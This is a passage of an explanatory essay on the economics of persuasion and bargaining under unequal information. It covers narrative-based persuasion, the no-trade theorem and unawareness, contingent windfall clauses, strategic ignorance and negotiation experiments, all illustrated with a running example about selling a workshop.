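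They apply this to *Good to Great*, a management book by Jim Collins, who picked eleven companies after their shares had done exceptionally well for fifteen years and looked for what they had in common. By their calculation, the story that these companies had changed explained their returns eight times better than the story that they had been lucky while their average performance stayed constant. When almost twenty more years of returns are included, the story of change explains them 25% less well than the story of luck. The book was still a bestseller fifteen years after it came out.

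An explanation can also mislead by getting cause and effect wrong. Charles and Kendall (2025) ran experiments on such explanations in *Causal Narratives*. In one hypothetical example from the paper, depression makes teenagers use social media more, not the reverse, so a ban would do nothing for depression. Parents may still impose one if they hear that social media causes depression and see accurate figures showing that the two go together.

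Someone who wants the listener to hold accurate beliefs might therefore do better with an inaccurate story. In the entrepreneur's case, one false interpretation leads to the correct forecast of 57% and fits the data 29 times better than the true one. If an adviser uses it, an optimistic persuader can raise the investor's forecast only to 76%. An honest accountant who tells the workshop's owner that some of the fall in orders is noise is at a disadvantage.

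Persuasion of this kind can leave a listener worse off on average, though it need not, whereas Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge could not end up worse off on average. Schwartzstein and Sunderam divide its effect into the benefit of learning to use evidence the listener would otherwise have misread or ignored, and the harm from the persuader's slant on that evidence. If the accounts justify a probability of 0.5 that the decline is permanent, a buyer who moves the owner's estimate from 0.2 to 0.8 has corrected one error but introduced another of the same size.

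### Rival persuaders and private messages

Adding a second persuader often corrects the problem when the rivals can reveal facts. For example, competing insurers may tell a customer about damage she has overlooked. The result is different when the rivals offer interpretations.

Suppose the owner's agent, who earns a percentage of the price, wants her to be optimistic, and the buyer wants her to be pessimistic. Either of them can tell her that the accounts would have looked the same whatever the future held. This explanation has a fit of 1, the highest possible, and leaves her belief at 0.2. If she were about to settle on a higher number, the agent would gain by offering it, and if she were about to settle on a lower one, the buyer would. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that when persuaders have opposite interests and the listener will consider any interpretation, she always ends up with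 her prior belief. Competition therefore protects the owner from the buyer's story but also stops her from learning anything from her accounts.

The order of speaking can change this. In a version where the jury starts from the prosecutor's conclusion when it hears the defence, the prosecutor may frame the evidence so well that no reply from the defence would lead to an acquittal.

Persuaders also do better when they can speak to each listener separately. Suppose a second investor, Oscar, thinks that 40% of funds are good and has a default interpretation with a fit of 64%. The broker can persuade Oscar and Pat separately, but not with the same story. To persuade Pat, the broker has to say that at most 25% of bad funds have high returns. That story has a fit of at most 55% for Oscar, so he rejects it. Oscar accepts only stories in which at least 40% of bad funds have high returns. Pat accepts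 those too, but they leave him at most 38% sure that the fund is good, so he doesn't invest.

If Pat had started at 25%, he would have invested without any persuasion, and hearing the story meant for Oscar would have put him off investing. A broker who has to send every customer the same newsletter faces this problem, but an AI system can avoid it by talking to each customer in private.

### Explanations supplied before the evidence

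So far the persuader has seen the evidence before choosing his story. *Tailored Stories* (Aina, 2024) studies a persuader who has to speak before he sees the evidence, or who never learns what the listener saw. He can still offer her several interpretations, and which one she adopts depends on the evidence.

Aina's main example is a politician whose supporters think it 70% likely that he will be the rightful winner of an election. In the official account, the count is almost always right. His party also spreads a story that the election is rigged against him, so that he would almost certainly be declared the loser if he had rightfully won. If the count goes his way, the official account fits the result better, and his supporters become almost certain that he is the rightful winner. If it goes against him, the story of rigging fits better, and their belief still rises, to 82%. The same two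 stories have the opposite effect on voters who start at 30%, who become almost certain that he did not rightfully win, whatever the result.

No investigation could have raised the judge's belief with every possible result. A persuader who supplies a story is limited too, because the probabilities that the story gives to all the possible results add up to 1, so a story that fits one result well must fit the others badly. For each belief that the persuader wants to induce, there is a highest fit that a story leading to it can have. Aina proves that the persuader can induce a set of beliefs, one for each possible result, exactly when these highest fits add up to at least 1.

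Suppose the workshop's owner has no default interpretation and will soon learn whether this year's orders rose or fell. The buyer wants her to be 80% sure of permanent decline in either case. She starts at 20%, so a belief of 80% allows a fit of at most 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. He can't do it, because the fits for the two results must add up to 1 and these would add up to at most 0.5. If he settles for 80% after a fall, the fit after a rise has to be at least 0.75, and her belief in that case can reach 0.2/0.75, or about 27%, so either result would leave her more pessimistic than she was.

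If she had started at 50–50, every belief would allow a fit of at least 0.5, and he could make her believe anything after either result. People with no firm view of their own are the easiest to manipulate this way.

A persuader can earn more money by knowing what the listener has seen. Aina describes a financial adviser whose commission depends on how much his clients bet on a rising market. If they think a rise is 70% likely, he can offer them two stories, one that success continues and another that what goes down must come up. Each client will adopt the story that fits her own experience and bet everything. If they think a rise is only 30% likely, he can at best persuade those with bad experiences to bet everything and those with good ones to bet 43%. Even then, he could get all of them to bet everything if he knew each client's experience and told her only the story that fit it.

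Listeners may notice that one speaker is telling them two incompatible stories. Aina suggests that they would be less likely to object if different members of the same party each told one.

### Hard to find, easy to adopt

All these models assume that the persuader can come up with an interpretation that the listener could not. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, offers a possible reason. In his model, a persuader has a collection of true facts and must choose which to present in order to raise the listener's belief in some claim to a given threshold.

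Choosing which facts to present is difficult because each fact can change the meaning of the others. A fall in the workshop's orders looks bad alone, less bad if the owner was ill that year, and bad again if her customers found another supplier while she was away. The persuader therefore can't just rate each fact separately and pick the best ones. With 30 facts, there are more than a billion possible selections, but checking one that someone else has found takes only one calculation.

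Wojtowicz argued that choosing persuasive facts is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for doing it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists. According to Wojtowicz, this difficulty explains why persuasion employs so many skilled people and why listeners accept arguments they did not think of themselves.

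Wojtowicz's conclusion still holds, although his proof was wrong. He started from a problem known to be hard, called exact cover, in which one is given a list of committees and must decide whether some of them can be chosen so that every person sits on exactly one chosen committee. Grastien (2025), in *Complexity Results of Persuasion*, points out that Wojtowicz's translation of this problem ensured only that no person sat on all the chosen committees, when it should have ruled out anyone sitting on more than one.

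Wojtowicz had also set the threshold at certainty, and Grastien shows that this case is easy. A true fact can only rule possibilities out, so if some selection of facts proves the claim, the full set does too. The persuader only has to check the full set. For the general case, Grastien gives a new proof that persuasion is hard to plan when the facts leave room for doubt. In this proof, the listener's belief reaches a threshold of about one half only if the chosen facts correspond to an exact cover.

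The result does not imply that a party with more computing power will always find the better argument, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases. Wojtowicz notes that some cases are easy, for example when each fact is a single measurement and the persuader wants the average to look high. The persuader then presents the highest measurements, so extra computing power gains him nothing. It also gains him little in the hardest cases. If the time needed doubles with every additional fact, a persuader with a thousand times the computing power can search about ten more facts than his rival in the same time.

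The advantage should be greatest at intermediate difficulty, where one party can complete the search and the other cannot. The theorem does not establish how many real arguments fall into this range. It also does not rule out shortcuts that usually find a good selection, and a persuader rarely needs the best one.

The account of the listener also has a gap. A listener who has all the facts could work out what they jointly imply as quickly as she checks a selection, and then it would not matter which facts the persuader stressed. The argument explains persuasion with public facts only if she can't attend to all of them at once. Wojtowicz accepts this and observes that people take time to notice patterns and to separate good explanations from bad ones.

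### Whether listeners discount an interested party

The workshop's owner knows that the buyer wants a low price, so she might reasonably treat his explanation of her accounts as a sales pitch and ignore it.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam allow for this by having the listener apply a stricter test to a biased persuader. If she required his interpretation to fit twice as well as her own, it would need a fit of 0.5, and he could still raise her belief in permanent decline, but only to 0.4 instead of 0.8. Her caution can backfire, because a listener who is harder to convince responds less to all evidence, including evidence that ought to change her mind.

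Experiments can measure how far people actually discount. In *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) gave pairs of participants the same ten-year record of a company's good and bad years and told them that the company had changed its chief executive once during that time. One participant, the investor, had to estimate the chance of a good year under the current chief executive. The other, the adviser, sent the investor a narrative consisting of a success rate before the change, a success rate after it and the year of the change.

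Some advisers earned more if the investor's estimate was high, some if it was low, and some if it was accurate. The investors did not know which type of adviser they had. In one version of the experiment, the advisers knew nothing beyond the shared record, and the investors knew that.

Even in this version, advisers moved investors' estimates in the direction that earned the advisers money. They also took care with the parts of the narrative that earned them nothing directly. In one illustration, the true success rate is 66% before a change of chief executive in year 6 and 50% after it. An adviser who wants a high estimate for the current chief executive might move the change to year 3, so that more of the good years count for that executive, and claim rates of 33% before the change and 72% after it.

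To test whether fit itself persuaded people, Barron and Fries varied how well the narratives fitted, and investors were more likely to believe those that fitted better. When investors had to choose between the true account and one that an adviser had made up, they chose the adviser's 49% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. They did not always choose the narrative with the better fit, so the theory describes only a tendency.

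Barron and Fries then tried three ways of protecting investors: telling them exactly how the adviser was paid, nudging them to be careful, and giving them private information. None of these brought the average investor closer to the truth. These results give little support to the objection that people will recognize when an interested party is misleading them, at least when they have no competing explanation of their own.

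The experiment differs from a sale because the investors had nothing to sell to their advisers and no price to defend, whereas the workshop's owner knows that the buyer saves money each time she lowers her estimate. The advisers were also human, and experiments showing that AI systems are persuasive do not by themselves show whether better explanations are the reason.

A good rival explanation did restrain the advisers. When Barron and Fries had them compete with a narrative that fitted the record well, the advisers made their own narratives fit better, and their claims about the company became less biased.

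## The view that knowing less can be made safe, and can sometimes help

The workshop's owner may have nobody to give her a rival explanation, but she can still ask why the buyer wants to trade at the price he is offering. If he may know something she doesn't, she can refuse, or ask for part of the proceeds without finding out what he knows. In some negotiations, a party even does better by not knowing.

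### What the other side's willingness reveals

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof showed how suspicion can shrink a market. Suppose half of all used cars are good and half are bad, or "lemons". A good car is worth 100 to its owner and 110 to a buyer, and a bad one is worth 40 to its owner and 50 to a buyer. Buyers can't tell them apart. A buyer who expected an average car would pay up to 80, but no owner of a good car will sell for less than 100. Only the bad cars are for sale, so no sensible buyer pays more than 50. The good cars go unsold, although each is worth 10 more to a buyer than to its owner.

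The buyers protect themselves without learning anything about any particular car. They only have to ask which sellers would accept a given price.

People often fail to consider what the other side's acceptance would imply. Collins, in *Bounded awareness*, describes a takeover problem in which a company is worth between $0 and $100 a share to its owners, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to a bidder. Only the owners know the value. An offer of $60 a share succeeds only if the shares are worth $60 or less to the owners. When it succeeds, the shares are worth an average of $30 to the owners and $45 to the bidder, who therefore loses an average of $15 a share. Every other offer above zero also loses money on average, so the bidder should offer nothing. The first people to try the problem, a group of MBA students, tended to bid between $50 and $75.

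### Trade based only on different information

Akerlof's market offers gains from trade because the cars are worth more to buyers than to sellers. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey considered two parties who start with the same beliefs, receive different private information and have no other reason to trade. They proved in 1982 that if both parties' willingness to trade is common certainty, neither can expect to gain, so at best they are indifferent. Common certainty means that both are certain of it, each is certain that the other is certain, and so on without end.

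The reasoning resembles the car buyers', because each side treats the other's willingness to trade as bad news. Suppose a man offers a woman 120 for her vacant plot, which would be worth the same to either of them. She reasons that he would offer 120 only if his information pointed to a higher value, so she should keep the plot. He reasons that she would accept only if her information pointed to a lower value, so he should withdraw the offer.

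Unawareness can interrupt this chain. In *Unawareness*, Schipper (2014) gives the example of a company worth $100 a share. The owner knows that a lawsuit the buyer has never considered might reduce this by $20. The buyer knows that an innovation the owner has never considered might add $20. Each also knows what the other has overlooked.

If each puts the chance of the event they know about at one half, the owner values a share at $90 and the buyer values it at $110. At a price of $100, both expect to gain $10. Neither takes the other's willingness to trade as a warning, because each believes that the other values a share at exactly $100 and so doesn't mind whether the sale happens. Someone who knew of both events would also value a share at $100, so neither expected gain is real.

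*Unawareness, beliefs, and speculative trade* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2013) proves that differing awareness can lead to such trades in some states of the world, even when the parties start with consistent beliefs. But part of the no-trade theorem still holds. There can never be common certainty that both parties strictly prefer to trade. In the share example, the owner wants the sale but thinks the buyer is indifferent.

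Even a tiny transaction cost rules out this kind of speculation, as Meier and Schipper (2014) point out in *Speculative Trade under Unawareness*, which also extends the theorem to infinitely many possibilities. If the paperwork cost each side $1, the owner would expect the buyer to lose $1 on the deal and so to refuse it. If he went ahead anyway, she would have reason to wonder whether he knew something she didn't.

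The protection depends on the parties thinking about each other's reasons. An owner who only compares the price with her own valuation would still sell. *Speculation under unawareness*, by Spyros Galanis, similarly shows that unawareness cannot produce speculation when the conditions for trade are common knowledge, but can in other settings unless awareness meets stronger conditions.

### How much suspicion a sale can bear

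The workshop is worth 40 more to the buyer than to the owner, even without the railway. A buyer with no special knowledge might well offer 120, so the owner can't infer from that offer that the buyer is hiding something.

Suppose she suspects that he may be. She gives probability *q* to the possibility that he knows of something that makes the workshop worth 30 more, on average, to whoever owns it. She has no idea what it could be. Her estimate of what she would be giving up is now 100 + 30*q*, so an offer of 120 is worth accepting as long as

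100 + 30*q* ≤ 120, or *q* ≤ 2/3.

At *q* = 1/2, she accepts and expects to gain 5. If he does know about the railway, she loses 10 on average, the same as if she had suspected nothing.

Now suppose there are no gains from trade. The workshop is worth 100 to both buyer and seller, or 130 to both if some hidden fact makes it more valuable. A buyer who knows of no such fact would not pay more than 100, so any higher offer must come from a buyer who does. The seller should therefore refuse anything below 130, and the buyer gains nothing by paying 130. She can refuse every offer without losing anything.

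Real gains from trade therefore leave room for exploitation. They give an ordinary buyer a reason to offer 120, so a better-informed buyer can make the same offer without standing out. An owner who refused every offer would also lose worthwhile sales.

The owner may not have the numbers this calculation requires. Meier and Schipper describe an argument by Grant and Quiggin that people who have been surprised before, and who notice that others are aware of different things, should conclude that they are probably overlooking something now. If they are also cautious about the unknown, they may be reluctant to speculate. But an owner who knows how often she has been surprised still doesn't know how large the next surprise will be. If the buyer's secret could be worth 100 on average instead of 30, she should accept 120 only if *q* is at most 1/5.

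### Offers that look too good to be true

Some offers are suspicious in themselves. In *Solution Concepts of Principal-Agent Models with Unawareness of Actions*, Chen and Zhao (2013) consider an employer who knows everything relevant to a job, including what the employee has overlooked. For instance, the employee may take a normal retirement plan for granted, not realising that the employer is free to provide a poor one.

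A naive employee judges the contract by the terms she can see. A more sophisticated employee, like the manager in the recall example, also checks whether the contract is the employer's best choice. If it isn't, she concludes that he has either made a mistake or set a trap. She assigns probability ρ to a trap and accepts only if the contract is still worth it on average.

The workshop's owner could do the same with an offer of 150, which is more than she thinks the workshop is worth to the buyer. Accepting would gain her 50 if he has made a mistake, but lose her 50 if he knows something that makes the workshop worth 200 to her. She should accept if ρ is below one half.

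In Chen and Zhao's employment example, exploitation is more likely when traps are rare, because employees then assume a strange contract is a mistake. If an employee can investigate whether a strange contract is a trap, she puts more effort into doing so when traps are common. That effort is a burden on her even when the employer turns out to be honest.

This kind of suspicion would not help the owner against the railway buyer. The buyer has no reason to offer 150 when 120, the price an ordinary buyer would offer, is enough. The test catches a careless exploiter, but Chen and Zhao's employer knows how the employee reasons and can design a contract that passes the test.

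How much she has to fear may also depend on how many other people are unaware. Von Thadden and Zhao (2012) study employers who face a mix of aware and unaware employees. The best contracts tell employees what they have overlooked if few are unaware, but leave them unaware if many are. Unawareness therefore tends to persist where it is already common.

Gathering more facts does not always help either. In separate work on the value of information, Galanis shows that accurate information can make an unaware person worse off. Suppose the workshop's buyer offers only 90. The owner thinks orders have a two in three chance of recovering, so she values the workshop at 100 and refuses. Then she learns, accurately, that orders will not recover. Given what she is aware of, she is right to lower her value to 60 and accept the 90. But she is unaware that her customers are leaving because the railway company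 is buying their premises, and that it will also pay 100 for her yard. She has sold a workshop worth 160, which she would have kept if she had heard nothing about the orders.

### A share of whatever turns up

The owner doesn't have to judge whether the buyer knows something if she can set terms under which the buyer's knowledge doesn't matter. She could offer to sell for 120 plus any later windfall, meaning any extra money the buyer gets for the site for reasons the two of them haven't priced in.

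If no railway comes, the buyer pays her 120 for a workshop worth 100 to her and 140 to him. If the railway company comes and pays 100 for the yard, he pays her 220 for a workshop worth 200 to her and 240 to him. Each of them gains 20 in both cases. On average she gets 120 + 0.3 × 100 = 150, the even-split price when both know about the railway.

With the contingent term, the two sides don't have to agree on how likely the railway is, because the owner's estimate doesn't affect whether the sale is worthwhile. With a fixed price, the sale failed if the buyer mentioned the railway and the owner then put its chance at 0.8.

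She also doesn't have to be able to name the railway, because the clause can refer to the resale price, which both parties understand whatever causes it to rise. English land lawyers call this kind of term overage.

She faces a worse choice if she only has a suspicion. If she makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand for 150, a buyer who knows about the railway will pay, but one who doesn't will walk away.

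| What the owner does | Her gain if the buyer knows of nothing | Her average gain if he knows of the railway | Her average gain if *q* = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 120 | 20 | −10 | 5 |
| Insists on 150 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Sells for 120 plus any windfall | 20 | 20 | 20 |

A buyer who expects no windfall gives up nothing by agreeing to the clause. If he refuses, she has some reason to raise *q*, although he might be refusing only to avoid future trouble with her.

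That trouble could arise in several ways. The buyer could use the yard himself, or rent it cheaply to another company he owns, so that no outsider could verify that there had been a windfall. If he rebuilds the workshop before selling it, the parties may dispute how much of the price is due to his work. Chen and Zhao assume a court that enforces only the written terms of a contract and refuses outside evidence about what an unclear term means. The words "any later windfall" might be worth very little in such a court. A precise formula would be easier to enforce, but it would cover only the kinds of gain that someone had thought to measure.

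The clause can also weaken the buyer's incentives. If the owner gets the whole windfall, the buyer has no reason to negotiate with the railway company. If negotiating would cost the buyer 10, he will do it only if he keeps more than 10 of the 100.

The owner can solve this by taking a smaller share. If her share of the windfall is *s* and the price is still 120, her average gain is 20 − 30 × (1 − *s*), which is not negative as long as *s* is at least one third. Any share from a third to just under nine-tenths therefore keeps her from losing on average and still gives him a reason to deal with the company.

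### Ignorance as a bargaining position

So far the owner's ignorance has been a weakness she has to make up for, but in the 1950s Thomas Schelling, a founder of the theory of bargaining tactics, argued that ignorance could be a strength. Conrads and Irlenbusch (2011), in *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining*, quote his claim that ignorance can be an advantage "if it is recognized and taken into account by an opponent". They illustrate it with two people about to collide on a crowded street. One is distracted and walks straight on, so the other, who has noticed, has to step aside.

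Suppose the owner has heard, wrongly, that a similar workshop sold for 160, and she will not accept less. The buyer knows about the railway, so the workshop is worth 170 to him. He can pay 160 and gain 10, or leave with nothing, so he does best to pay. She gains 30 on average, which is more than the 20 she would have got from an even split if she had fully understood the situation.

This works only if her mistaken price is below what the workshop is worth to the buyer. He would refuse to pay 175, and a buyer who had never heard of the railway would refuse even 160. The buyer must also believe that she won't give way, and he must be unable to correct her mistake, for example by showing her the record of the other sale. He must have no alternative worth more than 10 to him, and he must care more about the money than about punishing her stubbornness.

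The owner's false belief about the price helps her because it makes her refusal credible. Her ignorance of the railway doesn't produce the advantage, since the same ignorance earlier led her to sell for 120. An owner who knew better could get the same result by convincing the buyer that she would never accept less, but he would have more reason to suspect a bluff.

Roth and Schoumaker (1982), in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, describe the same effect in a case where nobody is mistaken about the goods. Suppose a man has bargained many times over how to split a sum of money and has always been given 80% of it, without knowing that all his opponents were working for the experimenter. If you bargain with him next and you both know his record, asking for more than 20% is risky in a game of final demands like Crawford's.

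Their experiment created such expectations. According to *Nash Bargaining*, a set of lecture slides on this research, players bargained over lottery tickets for a prize of $10 for one and $40 for the other. In the first 15 of 25 games, they played against a computer program that they believed was a person. In one group, the program led the $10 players to expect about 80% of the tickets and the $40 players to expect about 20%. In another, it led both to expect about half. In the last 10 games, the members of each group played one another and could see their opponents' earlier results. Roth and Schoumaker report that different expectations could be self-sustaining and led to different payoffs.

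### Is it better not to know the other side's position?

Conrads and Irlenbusch review several earlier tests of Schelling's claim. In a 1960 experiment, Siegel and Fouraker had buyers and sellers agree on a price and a quantity. The buyers could see both sides' profits, but the sellers could see only their own. The sellers tended to do better, though the difference was not statistically significant. Siegel and Fouraker proposed that people who couldn't tell what was realistic aimed higher, conceded less and took longer to agree.

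Poulsen and Tan (2007) found that even the opportunity to learn can backfire. A proposer suggested how to divide a sum with a responder, who had already set the smallest amount he would accept. Responders set a higher minimum when proposers could look it up. Proposers who looked offered exactly the minimum. A third of the proposers chose not to look, and they offered half.

Conrads and Irlenbusch's own experiment had 592 participants in Cologne. A proposer made a single offer, either A or B, and if the responder rejected it, both got nothing. The proposer always earned more from A. There was a 50% chance that A was also better for the responder. Otherwise their interests conflicted, and A gave the proposer €6 and the responder €1, while B gave them nearly equal amounts. The responder always knew which case applied.

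When the proposers also knew, 9 of the 16 whose interests conflicted with the responder's offered A, and 11 of 16 responders were willing to accept it. When the proposers did not know, 15 of 16 offered A, and 15 of 16 responders were willing to accept. Not knowing therefore helped the proposers, but the evidence that acceptance rose is weak because there were so few responders (*p* = 0.077, one-sided test).

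In another version, proposers could find out for free, and about a quarter chose not to. Conrads and Irlenbusch expected responders to resent this. But when interests conflicted, 7 of 12 responders accepted A from a proposer who had avoided finding out, and 14 of 35 accepted it from one who had found out. This difference could easily be due to chance. The difference was somewhat clearer in a version where half the attempts to find out failed, so responders couldn't tell whether a proposer's ignorance was deliberate. There, 21 of 31 accepted A from an ignorant proposer and 8 of 20 from an informed one.

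Some proposers seem to have used ignorance as an excuse. In the version where looking always worked, 23 chose ignorance, and 12 of them said they would have offered A even if they had known that interests conflicted. Of the 35 who did find this out, only 3 offered A.

This advantage differs from the one the owner has when she demands 160. The buyer pays her because he is better off with 10 than with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would also accept €1 from any proposer, informed or not. But the responders seem to have been more forgiving when the proposer couldn't have known that the offer was unfair, so this advantage should disappear against an opponent who doesn't care about intentions.

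The $5 and $20 lottery-ticket experiment tests the claim in open negotiation. Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, varied who knew both prizes and whether the players knew what each other knew. *Nash Bargaining* gives the percentage of pairs that failed to agree in each of the eight versions:

| Who knew both prizes | Players knew who had this information | Players did not know who had it |
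|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

Schelling's condition that the other side must recognise the ignorance matters most in the third row. Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, explains why so many pairs failed to agree there. A $20 player who knew only his own prize might honestly doubt that his opponent's was just $5. If the $5 player didn't know that the other was ignorant, he couldn't tell whether the doubt was genuine or a ploy. When he did know, failures fell from 33% to 19%.

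Roth's account gives little evidence that the ignorant player got a larger share, even where fewer negotiations failed. When players did not know who had the information, $5 players who knew both prizes got better terms but failed to agree more often, and the two effects cancelled out in their average result. A $20 player's average result depended on what the $5 player knew, but not on whether he himself knew both prizes.

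Huang, Kessler and Niederle (2023), in *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, measured what information is worth to each side of a sale. A buyer valued a good at 70 or 90, and it cost a seller 10 or 30 to supply it, with all four combinations equally likely. The buyer named a price and the seller accepted or refused. Altogether 374 people played 30 rounds, each with a randomly chosen partner. Each player knew his own value or cost, and the experimenters varied whether he also knew the other side's. In the last ten rounds, the available surplus was divided as follows, with the remainder lost to refused offers:

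| Who knew the other side's value or cost | Buyer's share | Seller's share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 54.2% | 31.9% |
| Only the buyer | 54.9% | 34.5% |
| Only the seller | 53.8% | 35.1% |
| Both | 49.2% | 39.0% |

Sellers earned more when they were informed, whether or not the buyer was informed. Being informed made almost no difference to buyers when the seller was uninformed, but it left them nearly 5 percentage points worse off when the seller was informed. Huang and colleagues conclude that in this setting sellers have a reason to seek information and buyers to avoid it. Some AI negotiators also do worse when they are informed.

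Uninformed sellers did badly partly because buyers with a value of 90 offered about as little as buyers with a value of 70. The sellers overestimated how many low offers came from buyers who could not afford more. Buyers benefited from not knowing the seller's cost, because sellers took this into account when judging their offers. When neither side was informed, sellers with a cost of 30 were 14 percentage points more likely to accept a given offer than when the buyer knew their cost.

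In both this experiment and the one in Cologne, ignorance helped the party who made the offer. The workshop's owner is responding to an offer, as the sellers were, and the sellers did better with information. To benefit as Schelling described, she would have to make the final demand herself. She also knows less than even the uninformed sellers, who knew that the buyer's value was either 70 or 90.

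## The view that better knowledge mainly makes better deals

When neither player in Huang and colleagues' experiment knew the other's value or cost, refused offers wasted about 14% of the available surplus. The case for better knowledge starts from losses like this. On this view, ignorance is harmful mainly because worthwhile sales fail and both sides miss terms that would suit them, and who gets the larger share matters less.

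### Why private information stops worthwhile sales

Suppose the workshop is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 240 to its owner, and the same is true, independently, for the buyer. Each knows only their own value. A sale is worthwhile when the buyer values the workshop more than the owner does, which happens half the time. If every worthwhile sale went ahead, the average gain would be 40, counting cases without a sale as zero.

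Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the item more than the owner does, if both parties act in their own interest, both are free to walk away and no outsider subsidises the deal. The theorem applies when the two ranges of possible values overlap, so that nobody can be sure a sale is worthwhile. If the owner's value were always below 120 and the buyer's always above it, a fixed price of 120 would always produce a sale.

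Garratt and Pycia explain that each party has to earn enough to make honesty worthwhile, and that the gains from trade cannot cover both amounts. The procedure could charge the buyer the owner's value, whatever he says his own is, so that he has no reason to understate it. He then keeps the whole gain. By the same reasoning, the owner should receive the buyer's value. If the workshop is worth 100 to her and 140 to him, he pays 100, she receives 140, and someone else has to supply the missing 40. Any other procedure that completes every worthwhile sale has at least as large a shortfall on average. Garratt and Pycia add that the theorem depends on people valuing money in proportion to its amount, whether or not they end up with the goods.

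In 1983 Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a simple procedure that shows how much is lost. The owner writes down an asking price and the buyer writes down a bid. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, the sale goes ahead at the price halfway between the two.

A buyer who bid his true value could do better by bidding slightly less. He would save money on every sale, and he would lose only sales that earned him almost nothing. The owner has the same reason to ask for more than her value. In the best equilibrium, an owner with value *c* asks for 2*c*/3 + 60 and a buyer with value *v* bids 2*v*/3 + 20. The sale goes ahead only if

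2*v*/3 + 20 ≥ 2*c*/3 + 60, or *v* − *c* ≥ 60.

They trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the owner's by at least a quarter of the whole range. With the usual values of 100 for the owner and 140 for the buyer, she asks for about 127, he bids about 113, and they miss a sale that would have gained them 40 in total.

About 44% of worthwhile sales fail this way. They are the least valuable, so the average gain falls only from 40 to 33.75, which is 27/32 of what was possible. No other procedure does better on average in this example. Even perfect knowledge on both sides could therefore add only 5/32 of the possible gains.

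Better knowledge on only one side can also let the failed sales go through, but it may not help the other side. Suppose the buyer names a single final price. If he knows only his own value, he does best to offer half of it, and on average he gains 20 and the owner gains 10. If he also knows her value, he offers just enough for her to accept whenever a sale is worthwhile. The total gain rises from 30 to 40, and all of it goes to the buyer.

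Real buyers may not manage this. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, buyers earned almost nothing extra from being the only informed side.

### An experiment with a hidden sum of money

Camerer, Nave and Smith (2019), in *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information*, studied how often people fail to agree when one of them knows more. They had 110 participants in California bargain in pairs over sums of $1 to $6, each equally likely. Only one player in each pair knew the sum. The pair had ten seconds to agree on how much the uninformed player would get, communicating only by moving their offers on a screen. If they failed, both got nothing.

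| Sum available | Pairs that agreed | Informed player's average payoff after a deal | Uninformed player's average payoff after a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 42% | $0.37 | $0.63 |
| $2 | 48% | $0.95 | $1.05 |
| $3 | 54% | $1.56 | $1.44 |
| $4 | 69% | $2.23 | $1.77 |
| $5 | 73% | $3.07 | $1.93 |
| $6 | 81% | $3.87 | $2.13 |

In theory, bargaining should fail more often over small sums, because otherwise an informed player would always claim that the sum was small. Suppose the players split whatever the informed player claims to have. A player who has $6 but claims $5 pays $2.50 and keeps $3.50, instead of keeping $3. The lie gains nothing if bargaining over a claimed $5 fails at least one time in seven, since 6/7 × $3.50 = $3. The same argument applies to each dollar below that, so bargaining over $1 should fail five times in seven. The actual failure rate also rose as the sum shrank, but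 less steeply.

The pairs lost an average of $1.13 a round from an average sum of $3.50, or nearly a third. The ten-second limit probably caused some of this loss. Camerer and colleagues had no comparison group in which both players knew the sum, so they could not measure how many deals that knowledge would have saved. Some pairs would probably have failed to agree anyway, as some pairs did in the lottery-ticket experiments even when both players knew both prizes.

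The informed player did well only when the sum was large. With $1 to divide, the uninformed player got the larger share, and most pairs failed to agree. An informed player with a small sum would probably have gained by proving how small it was.

### Trading one issue for another

So far, knowledge has only helped complete sales that should have happened anyway. When a deal covers several issues, knowing what each side cares about can also improve the terms.

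Suppose the owner keeps her workshop and orders a lathe. She and the manufacturer have to agree on a delivery time, from 2 to 10 weeks, and a warranty, from 0 to 8 years. His factory is busy, so getting his way on delivery is worth 80 to him and getting his way on the warranty is worth 20. Her priorities are the reverse, with 20 for delivery and 80 for the warranty. For each extra week of delivery time, he therefore gains 10 and she loses 2.5, and for each extra year of warranty, she gains 10 and he loses 2.5.

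If they meet halfway on both issues, each gets 50, but if she concedes on delivery and he concedes on the warranty, each gets 80. This trade works only if their priorities differ, much as a contingent term can make use of different estimates of the future.

If only the manufacturer knows both sets of priorities, the result is less equal. He can offer the halfway deal with four more weeks for delivery and one more year of warranty. She loses 10 from the delay and gains 10 from the extra year, so she has no reason to object.

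| Deal | Delivery | Warranty | Manufacturer gets | Owner gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway on each issue | 6 weeks | 4 years | 50 | 50 |
| Each gives way on the lesser issue | 10 weeks | 8 years | 80 | 80 |
| Only the manufacturer knows both sets of priorities | 10 weeks | 5 years | 87.5 | 50 |

He has got everything he wanted on delivery and kept three of the eight years of warranty. She is no worse off than if they had met halfway, but the whole gain from better knowledge has gone to him. If the figures are in money and the price can change too, he can do even better by giving her the full eight years and charging her 30 for the last three. He then gets 110 and she still gets 50.

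She can get a share without learning his priorities by offering several packages that are equally good for her. For example, she could let him choose between delivery in 2 weeks with a 4.5-year warranty, 6 weeks with 5.5 years, and 10 weeks with 6.5 years. Each package gives her 65. He picks the last, which gives him 83.75.

But she still has to decide how much to ask for. If every package gave her 90, the best he could get would be 40, and he would do better to insist on meeting halfway.

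### How far people find such trades

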